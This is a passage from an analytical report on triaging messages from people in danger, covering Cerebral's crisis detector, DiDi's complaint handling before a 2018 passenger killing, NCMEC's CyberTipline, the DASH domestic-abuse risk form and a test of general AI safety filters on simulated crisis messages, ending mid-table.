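Cerebral's general support staff used to read the chats and pass any crisis to a specialist team. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a detector that sends likely crises straight to that team. It has two stages. A keyword filter first looks for 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts", and drops any message that contains none of them. A logistic regression then gives each remaining message a probability of being a crisis:

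*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is high if phrase *i*, of up to five words, appears often in the message but rarely in others. Training sets the constant *b* and each phrase's weight *w*ᵢ. The method gives most phrases a weight of zero, which helps when there are far more possible phrases than training examples.

The labels recorded whether a message needed a specialist's attention because it suggested suicidal thoughts, homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. Ambiguous messages counted as crises. In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan gives the example of "I need help", which could be about booking an appointment. The labels didn't record how soon anyone needed to respond, so a description of a partner's controlling behaviour over several years would get the same label as a report of an attack tonight.

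Only 17 of 596 randomly chosen messages that had passed the filter were crises, so the researchers added 606 messages that patients had sent in the week before a recorded crisis. Of these, 365 were crises. They used 721 of the combined messages for training and 481 for testing, with crises making up about 32% of each set.

The other 241 added messages came from patients close to a crisis, which made them useful near misses, like the reports Facebook's reviewers had rejected. But the crisis records, like Facebook's, covered only cases that somebody had already reported.

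### Twenty false alarms for one miss

Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing their answers, the group settled on 20. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, Elkan's rule turns that ratio into a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. The researchers report using 1% instead, after searching for the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors.

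| | Past messages | Live messages, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

On past messages, the detector flagged about 440 of the 481. Only 35% of those flags were correct, barely better than the 33% it would have scored by flagging every message. The live results look much better partly because most live messages were easier to judge. The researchers point out that "Thanks for helping me meet with someone" is easier to dismiss than a despairing message from a patient who will report a crisis within days.

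The keyword filter also reduced false alarms. The live specificity of 97% applies only to the 9,795 messages that passed the filter. The filter let through about 9% of non-crisis messages and the regression flagged about 3% of those, so the full detector raised false alarms on 0.27% of non-crisis messages, or about 280 in the month. A single detector with 97% specificity on the whole stream would have raised about 3,000 false alarms and had a positive predictive value of roughly 15%.

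Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The median score of the live non-crisis messages was 1.9%, so a 1% threshold should have flagged more than half of those that reached the regression, but the reported specificity implies that it flagged about 3%. Either the live system used a higher threshold or one of the figures is wrong. A service that copied the 1% threshold could get more than 4,600 false alarms a month instead of 280.

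In one check, the researchers randomly discarded live non-crisis messages until crises were as common as in the earlier test. The chance that the detector would score a random crisis above a random non-crisis then fell from 98% to 82%. This drop is also hard to explain, because random discarding doesn't change the kinds of messages it compares and so should leave the measure about the same. The check therefore doesn't show that the lower base rate explains the better live results.

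### The crises the detector missed

Swaminathan and colleagues reviewed 17 missed crises. Four never reached the regression because the filter's list lacked the patients' wording, such as "tired of being alive" and "ER" (emergency room). The other 13 contained a listed phrase but scored too low. Staff can add missing phrases to the list, but only after someone finds a message the filter dropped.

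The paper's table of message characteristics lists 28 crises among the messages the filter removed, whereas the paper's other figure is four. Which figure is used noticeably affects the detector's overall sensitivity, which is the filter's sensitivity multiplied by the regression's.

| Crises removed by the filter | Filter's sensitivity | Misses by both stages | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
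| 4 of 557 | 99.3% | 17 | 96.9% |
| 28 of 557 | 95.0% | 41 | 92.6% |

With 28 crises lost at the filter, even a perfect regression would leave overall sensitivity at 95%.

Both counts include only the misses that somebody noticed. Specialists labelled every flagged message, but the researchers assumed an unflagged message was safe unless support staff passed it on. Company policy required staff to pass on every crisis, so the researchers expected few crises to go unrecorded. If 0.1% of the 92,676 messages the filter removed were unnoticed crises, there would be about 93 more misses, and overall sensitivity would fall to around 83%.

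If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of those messages and found no crises, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. A rate just below that could still mean dozens of missed patients a month.

The published results also combine all four kinds of crisis, so they don't show whether the detector misses some kinds more often than others. People being abused may describe where they are and who is nearby instead of how they feel. A list with phrases such as "negative thoughts" could easily drop the message from the woman in the bathroom.

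### From nine hours to ten minutes

Every ten minutes, a program collects the latest messages, runs the detector on them and posts likely crises to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each post includes the patient's words, the time of the message and a link to the patient's medical record. A specialist reads the post and presses a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. That mark also serves as a label for later training.

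Before the detector, Cerebral took more than nine hours on average to respond to chat messages, according to the company's internal analysis, though Stanford HAI puts the figure at ten hours. In October 2022, specialists reviewed flagged messages in a median of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that time passed before the message appeared in Slack. Specialists typically reviewed it within a minute after that, so running the program more often would shorten the wait without any improvement to the model.

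The fall in response time is too large to be explained by measurement differences alone, but the two figures are not fully comparable. The earlier figure is an average, which a few very long waits can raise, and it appears to cover chat messages in general. The later figure is a median and covers only messages that the detector flagged. It also measures the time until a specialist presses the button, which may be some time before anyone contacts the patient.

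It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the model, because Cerebral introduced it together with the Slack channel and the paper doesn't report how many specialists were on duty before or after. A rough estimate of the daily reading load, assuming one minute per message, gives some idea of what the model and the channel each contributed.

| Messages sent to specialists | Number a day | Reading time a day |
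|---|---|---|
| All patient messages | 3,305 | 55 hours |
| Those that pass the keyword filter | 316 | 5.3 hours |
| Those that the full detector flags | 26 | 26 minutes |

Specialists could not easily have read every message, but they could probably have kept up with the ones the keyword filter flagged. A word list and a staffed channel might therefore have achieved much of the improvement without the regression. However, only about one in 18 flagged messages would have been a crisis, which could have led to alert fatigue. The regression raised that share to about two in three.

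A comparison with Crisis Text Line also suggests that sending crisis messages directly to specialists mattered a great deal. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, Crisis Text Line's model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. Its counsellors were already answering a queue of people in distress, so it had only minutes to save, whereas Cerebral could save hours because its crisis messages had been sitting among routine ones that general support staff handled.

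Cerebral could test this by sending specialists everything that passes the keyword filter on some days and only the full detector's flags on others. Waiting times for the missed crises would offer another comparison, because those messages reached specialists by the old route in the same month and would show how fast it still was. The paper doesn't give those times, and it leaves any effect on hospital admissions or emergency visits to future research.

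A keyword match can also trigger an instant response without involving staff. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* describes a depression chatbot in Hong Kong that screens for terms such as "suicidal" and "giving up". A match pauses the conversation and displays crisis hotline numbers, but nobody comes to help unless the user calls. The research team reviews the system's responses weekly.

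Cerebral's results support using one broad detector when there are few enough flags for staff to read them all immediately. With 26 flags a day and specialists who respond within a minute, the order of the flags hardly matters. If the service received 50 times as many messages and had the same number of staff, specialists would face about 1,300 flags a day. They would then need to know which patients could wait, which the detector's labels don't indicate.

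### The complaint about a DiDi driver

On 24 August 2018, a driver for Hitch, DiDi's carpooling service, killed a 20-year-old passenger in Zhejiang province, in eastern China. It was the second killing of a Hitch passenger in three months. After the first, DiDi introduced compulsory face scans for drivers and restricted late-night rides, according to the South China Morning Post's *Didi rocked by second passenger killing in three months*. Neither measure could have stopped the second driver, who used his own identity documents, passed the face scan and picked up the passenger in the early afternoon.

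The day before the killing, another passenger had complained to DiDi that the driver repeatedly asked her to sit in the front, drove to a remote area and followed her after she got out. DiDi promised to investigate such complaints within two hours, but the agent who took this one did not follow up in that time, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Didi passenger killed amid China ride-hailing safety concerns*.

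Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2018) describes how DiDi sorted complaints, based on an interview with one of its customer service contractors. Frontline agents entered keywords from each complaint into a database and passed the complaint along a chain of staff. Words such as "robbery" and "rape" were supposed to send a complaint straight to security experts. The contractor said that agents received too much information, much of it false, and that something mentioned in only one complaint "does not attract enough attention".

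As DiDi described the earlier complaint, its three details together suggest a driver who was trying to isolate women, and he was still accepting bookings. The complaint alleged neither robbery nor rape, a request to sit in the front is hardly an offence, and the passenger had got away. The person in most danger was his next passenger, who had not yet booked a ride and could not have written to DiDi about him.

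Complaints about drivers therefore have a deadline, unlike most messages from people in distress. A company can see when a driver is about to accept another booking and can pause the account until someone reads the complaint. Most drivers who receive such a complaint will never attack anyone, so many pauses would cost innocent drivers some income. The pause could still be worthwhile if it is short and DiDi pays for the lost time.

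### Seven calls to customer service

What's on Weibo, a site that covers Chinese social media, compiled a timeline from Chinese news reports. The table combines that timeline with the other accounts.

| Time on 24 August | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13:00 | The ride begins. |
| 14:09 | The passenger writes to a friend that she is scared and that the driver has taken a deserted mountain road. |
| 14:14 | She asks for help, and her messages stop. |
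| 15:42 | The friend, who has contacted DiDi seven times within an hour, is told to wait patiently. |
| Before 16:00 | The passenger is dead, by Caixin Global's account. |
| 16:22 | The friend reports the case to the police. |
| 17:42 | The friend asks DiDi for the driver's details, and DiDi refuses. |
| 18:13 | DiDi gives the police the driver's and vehicle's details. |

Anyone could see, without a better classifier, that the friend's calls were urgent. Caixin Global reports that agents repeatedly told the friend they had "no authority" to act. According to What's on Weibo, DiDi had outsourced customer service, and the agents could not see detailed information about drivers and trips. Even an agent who judged the danger correctly had no way to intervene, unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, who could have acted on the software's correct alerts but often didn't.

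DiDi told the South China Morning Post that it could not verify requests from friends and family, and that without the passenger's permission it could share details only with law enforcement. Such a rule makes sense, because a stalker could pose as a worried friend to find out where a woman is. But an agent with access to the trip could have checked the car's location and contacted the police without telling the friend anything.

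The police also spent nearly two hours trying to get the driver's details, according to Caixin Global, which fits the times in the table. The China Project's *Didi reeling amid public anger after second female passenger murdered* quotes a New York Times report in which officers said DiDi had told them to expect a wait of three to four hours. If the passenger was dead before 16:00, a faster answer to the police after 16:22 could not have saved her. The best chances to help came earlier, when DiDi received the complaint about the driver and the friend's first calls.

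DiDi also had a signal that didn't come from a message, because the driver went far off the suggested route. This did not trigger any safety check. A detour alone is weak evidence of an attack, since drivers also leave the route to avoid traffic, but it is much stronger when combined with the other signals. An invented calculation shows this. Suppose that one trip in a million involves an attack, and that each signal is more common in those trips than in others by the factor in the table.

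| Evidence so far | Factor | Odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Large detour | 100 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Complaint about the driver the day before | 50 | 1 to 200 |
| Friend reports a plea for help | 1,000 | 5 to 1 |

The friend's report alone would put the odds of an attack at only about 1 to 1,000, which may be why agents who see many false reports learn to discount them. With all three signals, an attack is more likely than not, though multiplying the factors assumes that the signals are independent. A detector that reads one complaint or call at a time cannot make this calculation, and neither could agents without access to trip data.

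### What DiDi changed

DiDi suspended Hitch and removed two executives. It also acknowledged failing to act swiftly on the earlier complaint and having a "cumbersome process of information sharing with the police", according to CGTN's *More details emerge* (2018). China's transport ministry later called the company's emergency systems "weak and ineffective" and criticised its poorly trained staff and weak links with the police, according to Caixin Global's *China Regulator Slams Didi Over Safety as Startup Pledges Fixes* (2018).

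Many of the changes dealt with how quickly the company could act:

- DiDi planned to spend $20 million on customer service and build a team of 8,000 by the end of the year (Engadget (2018) reported the plan in September).
- It set up a round-the-clock unit and pledged to give police the information they needed within ten minutes, according to CGTN's *DiDi pledges to provide police with needed information within 10 minutes* (2018).
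- By 2019 it had a separate hotline for emergencies and safety experts who could intervene in person, as reported by Song, in *Didi to spend nearly USD 300 million on safety*.
- It also trained software to notice detours, long stops and trips that end early. These start a four-step process that includes app notifications and automated calls.

DW reports that two government ministries ordered ride-hailing companies to set up 24-hour emergency teams and give police real-time information on drivers and passengers.

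DiDi's new emergency button required one tap to open a page and a second to call or text the police. DiDi told TechNode (2018) that the vast majority of users tapped once to test the button and went no further. The second tap prevented many false alarms but added a step for anyone in danger. Passengers who called the police then had to give their location and vehicle details aloud, within earshot of the driver, according to Sixth Tone's *Didi to Further Improve 'Call Police' Feature After Customer Complaint* (2018).

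Automated check-in calls could cause a similar problem if the driver hears them or has taken the passenger's phone. The woman in the bathroom asked not to be called for much the same reason. DiDi's ten-minute pledge was a useful target because it set a deadline for action, but neither CGTN nor Song reports how often the company met it.

### How Uber sorts safety reports

In 2018 Uber planned to use machine learning to identify the type of behaviour in each report, then have specially trained staff contact the customer, according to Fortune (2018). Uber and outside experts had developed a shared set of categories for sexual misconduct and assault. Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, writes in *Uber’s record on safety is clear* that there are 21 categories and that Uber publishes figures for the five most serious.

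Court records show that Uber received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct in the United States from 2017 to 2022, or about 183 a day. Nilles says that the vast majority concerned less serious behaviour, such as staring or flirting, and that most of the reports are unaudited. The most serious kind occurred in about one trip in five million. That is about 1,260 cases over the 6.3 billion trips in that period, or 0.3% of the number of reports.

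Uber told SAN that specialised teams work around the clock to review and classify every report (*Court filings cite 400K sexual misconduct reports; Uber defends safety record*). But Dingell (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Uber's chief executive that employees typically don't investigate complaints the company considers "less serious", and that the reported drivers get warnings and training they don't have to acknowledge or complete. Her letter, which draws on New York Times investigations, also mentions one-word reports and false complaints from passengers seeking free rides.

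A category based on what has already happened can be a poor guide to what a driver will do next. The complaint DiDi received the day before the killing involved no reported physical contact, so a similar system might have classed it as less serious. Nilles says that Uber bans drivers or riders after multiple safety reports, even less serious ones. That rule would catch some repeat offenders, but a driver with only one complaint could still attack his next passenger.

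## Abuse disclosures: finding the person in danger among many reports

Police who receive a report of child sexual abuse online may have only one image and an account name to help them find the child. In the United States, these reports go through the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and marked just over 53,000 of them, about 1 in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

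### From an image match to a report

American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to look for it. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that this is because a duty to search would make platforms agents of the government, and courts could then throw out whatever the platforms found without a warrant.

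Many platforms search anyway, mainly by hash matching. Software turns each uploaded image into a short code and compares it with a list of codes for known abuse images. Some platforms also run classifiers to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued. A match or a high classifier score can lead to a report without any employee opening the file.

Hash matching detects harm very accurately, but it is a poor guide to urgency. A match means the image is already known, so the child in it may be safe or grown up. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. An image that matches nothing is more worrying, because someone may have made it this week. NCMEC's analysts therefore label each file with details such as the child's estimated age, and software recognises later copies so that staff can concentrate on newer images.

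A known image can still lead police to a child in danger, since the person sharing it may be abusing someone else. Grossman and colleagues cite an investigation in which a single uploaded image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse.

### How the clearing house marks urgent reports

NCMEC finds urgent reports through notifications from platforms, internal alerts and staff who read the chats and files. A platform can mark a report as escalated, but NCMEC may decide otherwise. Inexperienced platform employees sometimes escalate a shocking image without realising that it is decades old and that police identified the child long ago.

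In *Lost and Exploited*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, NCMEC vice president Shehan (2026) describes a case where the process worked. In February 2026, NCMEC received images of an infant boy's abuse. Analysts judged that the images were new and used data stored in the files to find a likely address in Louisiana. Within five hours of NCMEC's referral, police had identified the boy and arrested the offender. The five hours don't include the time the report spent with the platform and NCMEC before the referral.

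The 53,000 figure counts reports flagged as urgent, so it doesn't measure how many children were in danger. In its report, NCMEC doesn't say how many of the flags were correct or how many urgent cases it missed. If only 1 in 1,000 of the other reports concerned a child in current danger, that would be another 21,000 reports.

### Why police can't tell the reports apart

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and the platforms. Their central finding is that two reports can look nearly identical to an officer, each describing one person who uploaded one file, yet one yields nothing and the other would uncover ongoing abuse if investigated.

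Reports in the United States often go to one of 61 regional task forces, where a single detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about eight every working day. Officers told the researchers that they look for names they recognise, such as registered sex offenders, and for people in positions of trust, such as teachers. One officer called the process more of an art than a science. Another said that many of his big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

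Part of the problem is that platforms have strong reasons to report too much. An employee of one platform told the researchers that failing to report an illegal image could bring a $300,000 fine. If an unnecessary report costs the platform a dollar, then under Elkan's rule it should report anything with more than about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being illegal. Most omissions never lead to a fine, so the real threshold would be higher, but still very low. The platform doesn't pay for the officer's time. Closing a report about a widely shared meme takes several minutes, and some officers get a search warrant before they discover that it is a meme.

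The warrants result from two court rulings, in 2016 and 2021. In the first, a federal appeals court decided that NCMEC counts as part of the government or its agent when it opens people's files. Under the two rulings, neither NCMEC nor the police may open a file without a warrant unless someone at the platform has already viewed it. Other courts disagree, but many officers now get a warrant to be safe. Fully automatic reporting saves the platform time, but it can therefore delay the first human look at the image.

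This problem affects chats most, although they often contain the best evidence of what is about to happen, such as an adult arranging to meet a child. In 2024 NCMEC had no standard format for submitting them. Platforms could paste the conversation into a free-text box or attach it as a file, but NCMEC couldn't open the file unless the platform had confirmed that an employee had viewed it.

Outside information can distinguish between two reports that look the same. NCMEC commissioned software to check whether an internet address in a report also appeared in records of abuse images on file-sharing networks. A report with a matching address would deserve attention first. The software was ready in 2020, but NCMEC still hadn't connected it to its systems when the researchers visited in early 2024. A better image classifier couldn't have supplied this information, because both reports might contain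 the same image.

The interviews explain well why sorting is hard, but they can't show how many children the police miss. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%, but officers chose which reports to pursue, so nobody knows what share would reveal abuse if police investigated them all. A task force could estimate that share by fully investigating a random sample of low-priority reports, but each investigation can take months.

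### What has changed since the Stanford study

The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement (attempts to draw a child into sexual activity). Both can involve a danger that is still developing. Shehan says platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Enticement reports reached 1.4 million in 2025, and in more than 800 of them an offender had travelled to meet a child.

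Total reports have fallen from 36.2 million in 2023, partly because platforms can now combine many copies of a meme into one report. The number marked urgent fell by a smaller proportion, from 63,892 to about 53,000, so the urgent share of reports rose from 0.18% to 0.25%.

In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that together sent 81% of the 2025 reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026) lists NCMEC's complaints about them. Only 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr included any location, and the location was often missing even from those Grindr had marked as high priority, which made the urgency flag of little use to police.

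Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million reports about possible abuse images in AI training data, and police could not act on any of them. When people at Amazon reviewed the reports, they confirmed 4,376 and found that 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

NCMEC also complained that Meta had failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta (2026) replied that NCMEC had asked it to focus on the most urgent suicide cases. Both accounts could be true, since a higher threshold for escalation means more misses. Whether 11 misses is a lot depends on how many such cases there were.

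Meta's reply also shows how much routing matters. In September 2025 the company and NCMEC introduced a separate report type for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, so that these would not go straight to the task forces. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta discovered the error in January 2026. Fixing it involved no change to the detectors and, Meta says, cut the number of reports without abuse images reaching the task forces by about 45%.

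By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. Snapchat now includes more of each conversation, for example, and Amazon has people check images from the public web before it reports them. The committee's summary gives no figures on whether police now reach children sooner.

### Twenty-seven questions about domestic abuse

Police who respond to domestic abuse can usually speak to the victim, so they have a chance to ask about the danger directly. Most British forces have used a form called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence). It has 27 questions, such as whether the victim is very frightened and whether she has tried to leave in the past year. The officer then grades the risk:

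- **High:** serious harm could happen at any time.
- **Medium:** serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change.
- **Standard:** there is no evidence that serious harm is likely.

In *Dashing Hopes?*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) compared these grades with what happened over the next year, using records from a large British city police force. Their main analysis covered 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners, at most one per couple. They counted serious harm as any later violent or sexual offence against the same victim that was at least as severe as assault with injury.

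Serious harm followed 5.6% of the incidents (about 2,330 victims), but officers had graded only 3.7% (about 1,540) as high risk. Even if every high grade had been correct, officers would have missed a third of these victims. The researchers call the grades "little better than random". Assigning the same number of high grades at random would have identified about 86 of the 2,330 victims.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the answer to each question was at best weakly related to later harm. Even a statistical model trained on the answers did only modestly better than the officers. Turner and colleagues think a likely cause is the difficulty of encounters between police and victims. A woman may play down the violence if she fears what her partner will do after the officers leave.

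The study is an imperfect test of the grades because it counts only offences that police recorded, and because a high grade brings extra support, which may have prevented some of the harm the officer correctly foresaw. But that support can't explain the misses among victims who never got a high grade.

Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) risk assessment*, using a database of about 25,000 incidents. High grades were about five times as common before deadly violence as in cases with no further abuse. Given one random case from each group, DASH would rank the one that preceded deadly violence higher 67% of the time. Removing the questions that had no predictive value raised this to 80%.

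This comparison was easier than an officer's real task because it left out people who suffered further abuse that was neither deadly nor persistent. The shorter form also needs testing on new cases, because the questions that worked best in one set of records may work less well in another.

### What the replacements measure

*Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) describes a machine-learning model that predicted abuse more accurately than the DASH-based grades did. Adding the DASH answers barely improved the model, so its advantage came from other information. As with the file-sharing records, better sorting depended on information that was not in the message or interview.

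The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, instead developed a new questionnaire, DARA, with more questions about coercive and controlling behaviour. In a pilot, the proportion of officers who reached the same decision about risk as a domestic abuse expert rose by 38%. The size of that gain depends on the starting proportion, as with Crisis Text Line's lower miss rate. The figure also measures only agreement with an expert, as the labels for suicide detectors often do, and not whether DARA identifies the people who later come to harm.

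DARA has not fully replaced the older DASH form. Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse* cites a BBC information request which found that more than half of police forces still used DASH. In *Risk pathways and our position on DASH*, the charity SafeLives defends the form as an aid to professional judgement that several agencies can share, and notes that DARA is only for police and doesn't cover honour-based abuse. The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) describes a murder case in which a watchdog's report questioned the DASH form but also found that the officer who filled it in was inexperienced and lacked supervision.

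### A danger that lasts for years and peaks in a day

A dispatcher can't tell whom to help tonight from a forecast for the coming year, even an accurate one. Suppose a woman has a 0.01% chance of serious assault on an ordinary day, and a 2% chance on the day she tells her partner she is leaving. Her risk over the year is about 5.5%, close to the average in Turner and colleagues' data, but her risk that day is 200 times her risk on an ordinary day. The DASH question about separation covers the whole past year, and victims answered yes in 42% of the partner cases, so the answer can't identify the day.

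The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* calls an assessment "a snapshot in time" and warns that risk can change very quickly. A message service has an advantage because it can reassess someone each time she writes. "He shouts at me most nights" and "I've packed, I'm going when he's asleep" could come from the same woman a month apart. A detector that reads only the second message might miss the danger because that message mentions no violence, but one that has kept the first can detect that something has changed.

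Abuse of a child can follow a timetable too. In an invented example, a child tells a chatbot, "My stepdad hurts me when Mum works nights. She's working tonight." The label "child abuse" would be correct, but it would be the same if the mother's next night shift were two weeks away. Someone has to read the second sentence to know that the child could be hurt again within hours.

### When the writer is the victim

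A safety filter that blocks the stepdaughter's message because it describes violence against a child may leave her with an error notice in place of help. She has broken no sensible rule, but a system that treats harmful content as something to remove makes no distinction between describing abuse and committing it. (Whether safety filters recognise messages about abuse and neglect at all is a matter for the next case.)

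The problem is harder for image detectors because the image may be illegal no matter who sends it. In sextortion, an offender gets a sexual image from a child and threatens to share it unless the child pays or sends more. The child may have made the image, so the person reported for uploading it can be the victim. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that some reports about images children had made of themselves require only outreach to the child.

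Financial sextortion can be extremely urgent. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of it a day in 2025, and knows of at least three dozen American boys who have died by suicide after being blackmailed this way. Meta says it removes material that sexually exploits children, whatever the context or the sender's reason for sharing it. That protects the child from further exposure. But a boy may attach the image when he asks for help, so a platform should be able to block the image and still send his text to a trained person.

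NCMEC's Take It Down service avoids treating such a child as a suspect. It creates a hash of the image and gives the hash to participating platforms, which can find and remove copies. People used the service more than 130,000 times in 2025. The CyberTipline received about 5,700 reports directly from victims that year, more than twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than 3 in every 10,000 of its reports. A detector trained mainly on the platforms' reports would therefore have very few examples of how victims themselves ask for help.

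### Deadlines set by law

Laws that require reporting can also set deadlines. American platforms must report child exploitation to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible", as Grassley notes in a letter to the organisation. Teachers, doctors and others who must report suspected child abuse may have different time limits.

The duty to report depends mostly on the category of the offence. When Grossman and colleagues wrote in 2024, the law required platforms to report apparent violations, but allowed and did not require them to report planned or imminent ones. A platform therefore had to report a decades-old image promptly but could choose whether to report a threat to abuse a child the next day. Legal deadlines also run from when the organisation learns of the abuse, regardless of when the abuser will next be alone with the child. They are best treated as the latest acceptable time, with triage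 setting an earlier one where necessary.

Some cases also need a fast reply from the platform. Meta says it resolved more than 9,000 emergency requests from American authorities in 2024, in an average of 67 minutes.

### When the response adds to the danger

Abusers often watch their victims' phones. The Cyber Helpline's *Jess Phillips is Right* lists spyware, monitoring of devices and accounts, and misuse of smart home equipment among the methods victims may face. An abuser could therefore see a notification offering help with domestic abuse before the victim does, answer a returned call, or find a helpline number in the chat history. An alert sent to a parent could reach the person who is hurting the child. A police visit may do no more than distress someone wrongly flagged as suicidal, but it can show an abuser that his victim has told somebody.

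The simple cost rule leaves this out, because it assumes that a correct escalation does no harm. If *C_R* is the harm that the response does to someone who really is in danger, escalating is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN* − *C_R*)

as long as *C_R* is smaller than *C_FN*. If it is larger, that response is worse than doing nothing, however certain the detector is.

Suppose a false alarm has a harm score of 1 and a miss has a score of 50. The table uses invented harm scores for three ways of responding to the woman in the bathroom.

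| Response | Harm to a person in danger (*C_R*) | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alert to a trained reviewer | 0 | 2% |
| Discreet reply in the same chat | 5 | 2.2% |
| Phone call | 45 | 17% |

Each response therefore needs its own threshold, just as Crisis Text Line's queue and its calls to the police need separate ones. If a sender hasn't said what contact is safe, the first reply can ask whether she can write and how to reach her, in words that would look ordinary to someone reading over her shoulder.

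## General safety filters tested on messages from people in crisis

When someone tells a chatbot about abuse or neglect, a general safety filter may be the only software that checks the message for danger. Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested two such filters on simulated messages from people in crisis (*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health*, 2025). OpenAI's filter flagged 49% of messages about abuse and 10% of those about neglect, and it missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages overall. Much of this result comes from the categories the filter uses.

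### What the filters output

The moderation model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sorts content into 13 categories, three of which concern self-harm:

- **Self-harm:** content that promotes, encourages or depicts it.
- **Self-harm/intent:** statements by people who are harming themselves or intend to.
- **Self-harm/instructions:** content that encourages it or gives advice on how to do it.

All three definitions include suicide and eating disorders. For each category, the model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the content belongs in that category. Someone who has intended suicide for months without setting a date could score 0.99 for intent, while someone about to act could score 0.6 because their wording is vaguer. OpenAI suggests using the scores to route messages or fill human review queues, but a queue sorted by these scores would put the person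 about to act behind the person with no date set.

The filter from the chip maker NVIDIA rates a message as safe or unsafe and names which of 23 categories it violates. These include suicide and self-harm, violence and threats, as well as profanity, malware and copyright. A newer version, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, gives the same kind of output.

Neither list has a category for neglect or psychosis. A message about abuse fits only if it also contains something the lists cover, such as a description of violence. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA added confessions to its category for criminal planning because a perpetrator might disclose a crime to a chatbot, but NVIDIA's list has no equivalent category for the victim.

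The training data for NVIDIA's filter has a similar focus. Many of the prompts came from collections for testing whether chatbots would give harmful answers. Annotators were instructed to label a text "Safe" if it was not toxic and "Needs Caution" if they were unsure. The guidelines' example of an unsure case was a speaker accusing someone of wanting to hurt them. For the models in the paper, Ghosh and colleagues treated every "Needs Caution" text as safe, which affected 13% of the human-labelled examples. These choices make sense for a toxic content filter, but the labels don't record whether the writer needs help.

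### The Verily study

Nelson and most of his colleagues work for Verily, an American health technology company that has built its own crisis filter. They used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half were crisis messages: 100 each about abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others, and 100 that combined several of these. The other half were routine health messages, such as those about appointments, bills and test results. Two clinicians labelled every message as a crisis or not, and their agreement was almost perfect (0.99).

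Verily's filter is a large language model with detailed instructions. It first decides whether a message describes a crisis, then which kind. For the other two filters, a flag in any category counted as detecting the crisis.

The researchers also tested all three filters on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from Aegis 2.0, a dataset NVIDIA used to train its filter. Half of the messages were crises.

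| | Verily's filter | OpenAI's filter | NVIDIA's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated messages** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 99.9% | 75.6% |
| Crises missed, of 900 | 9 | 523 | 217 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 7 | 1 | 220 |
| **NVIDIA's messages** | | | |
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 85.9% | 89.9% | 88.6% |
| Crises missed, of 397 | 7 | 47 | 37 |
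| False alarms, of 397 | 56 | 40 | 45 |

Verily's filter had significantly higher sensitivity than the others on both sets. But on NVIDIA's messages its lead over OpenAI's filter shrank from 57 percentage points to 10, and the three filters' specificities did not differ significantly.

### How much the categories explain

The gap narrowed largely because all of NVIDIA's messages were about a subject that both general filters cover. The results for each kind of simulated crisis show the same effect. Nelson and colleagues judged how well each filter's intended use matched each kind of crisis.

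| Kind of crisis | Match with OpenAI's filter | OpenAI's sensitivity | Match with NVIDIA's filter | NVIDIA's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
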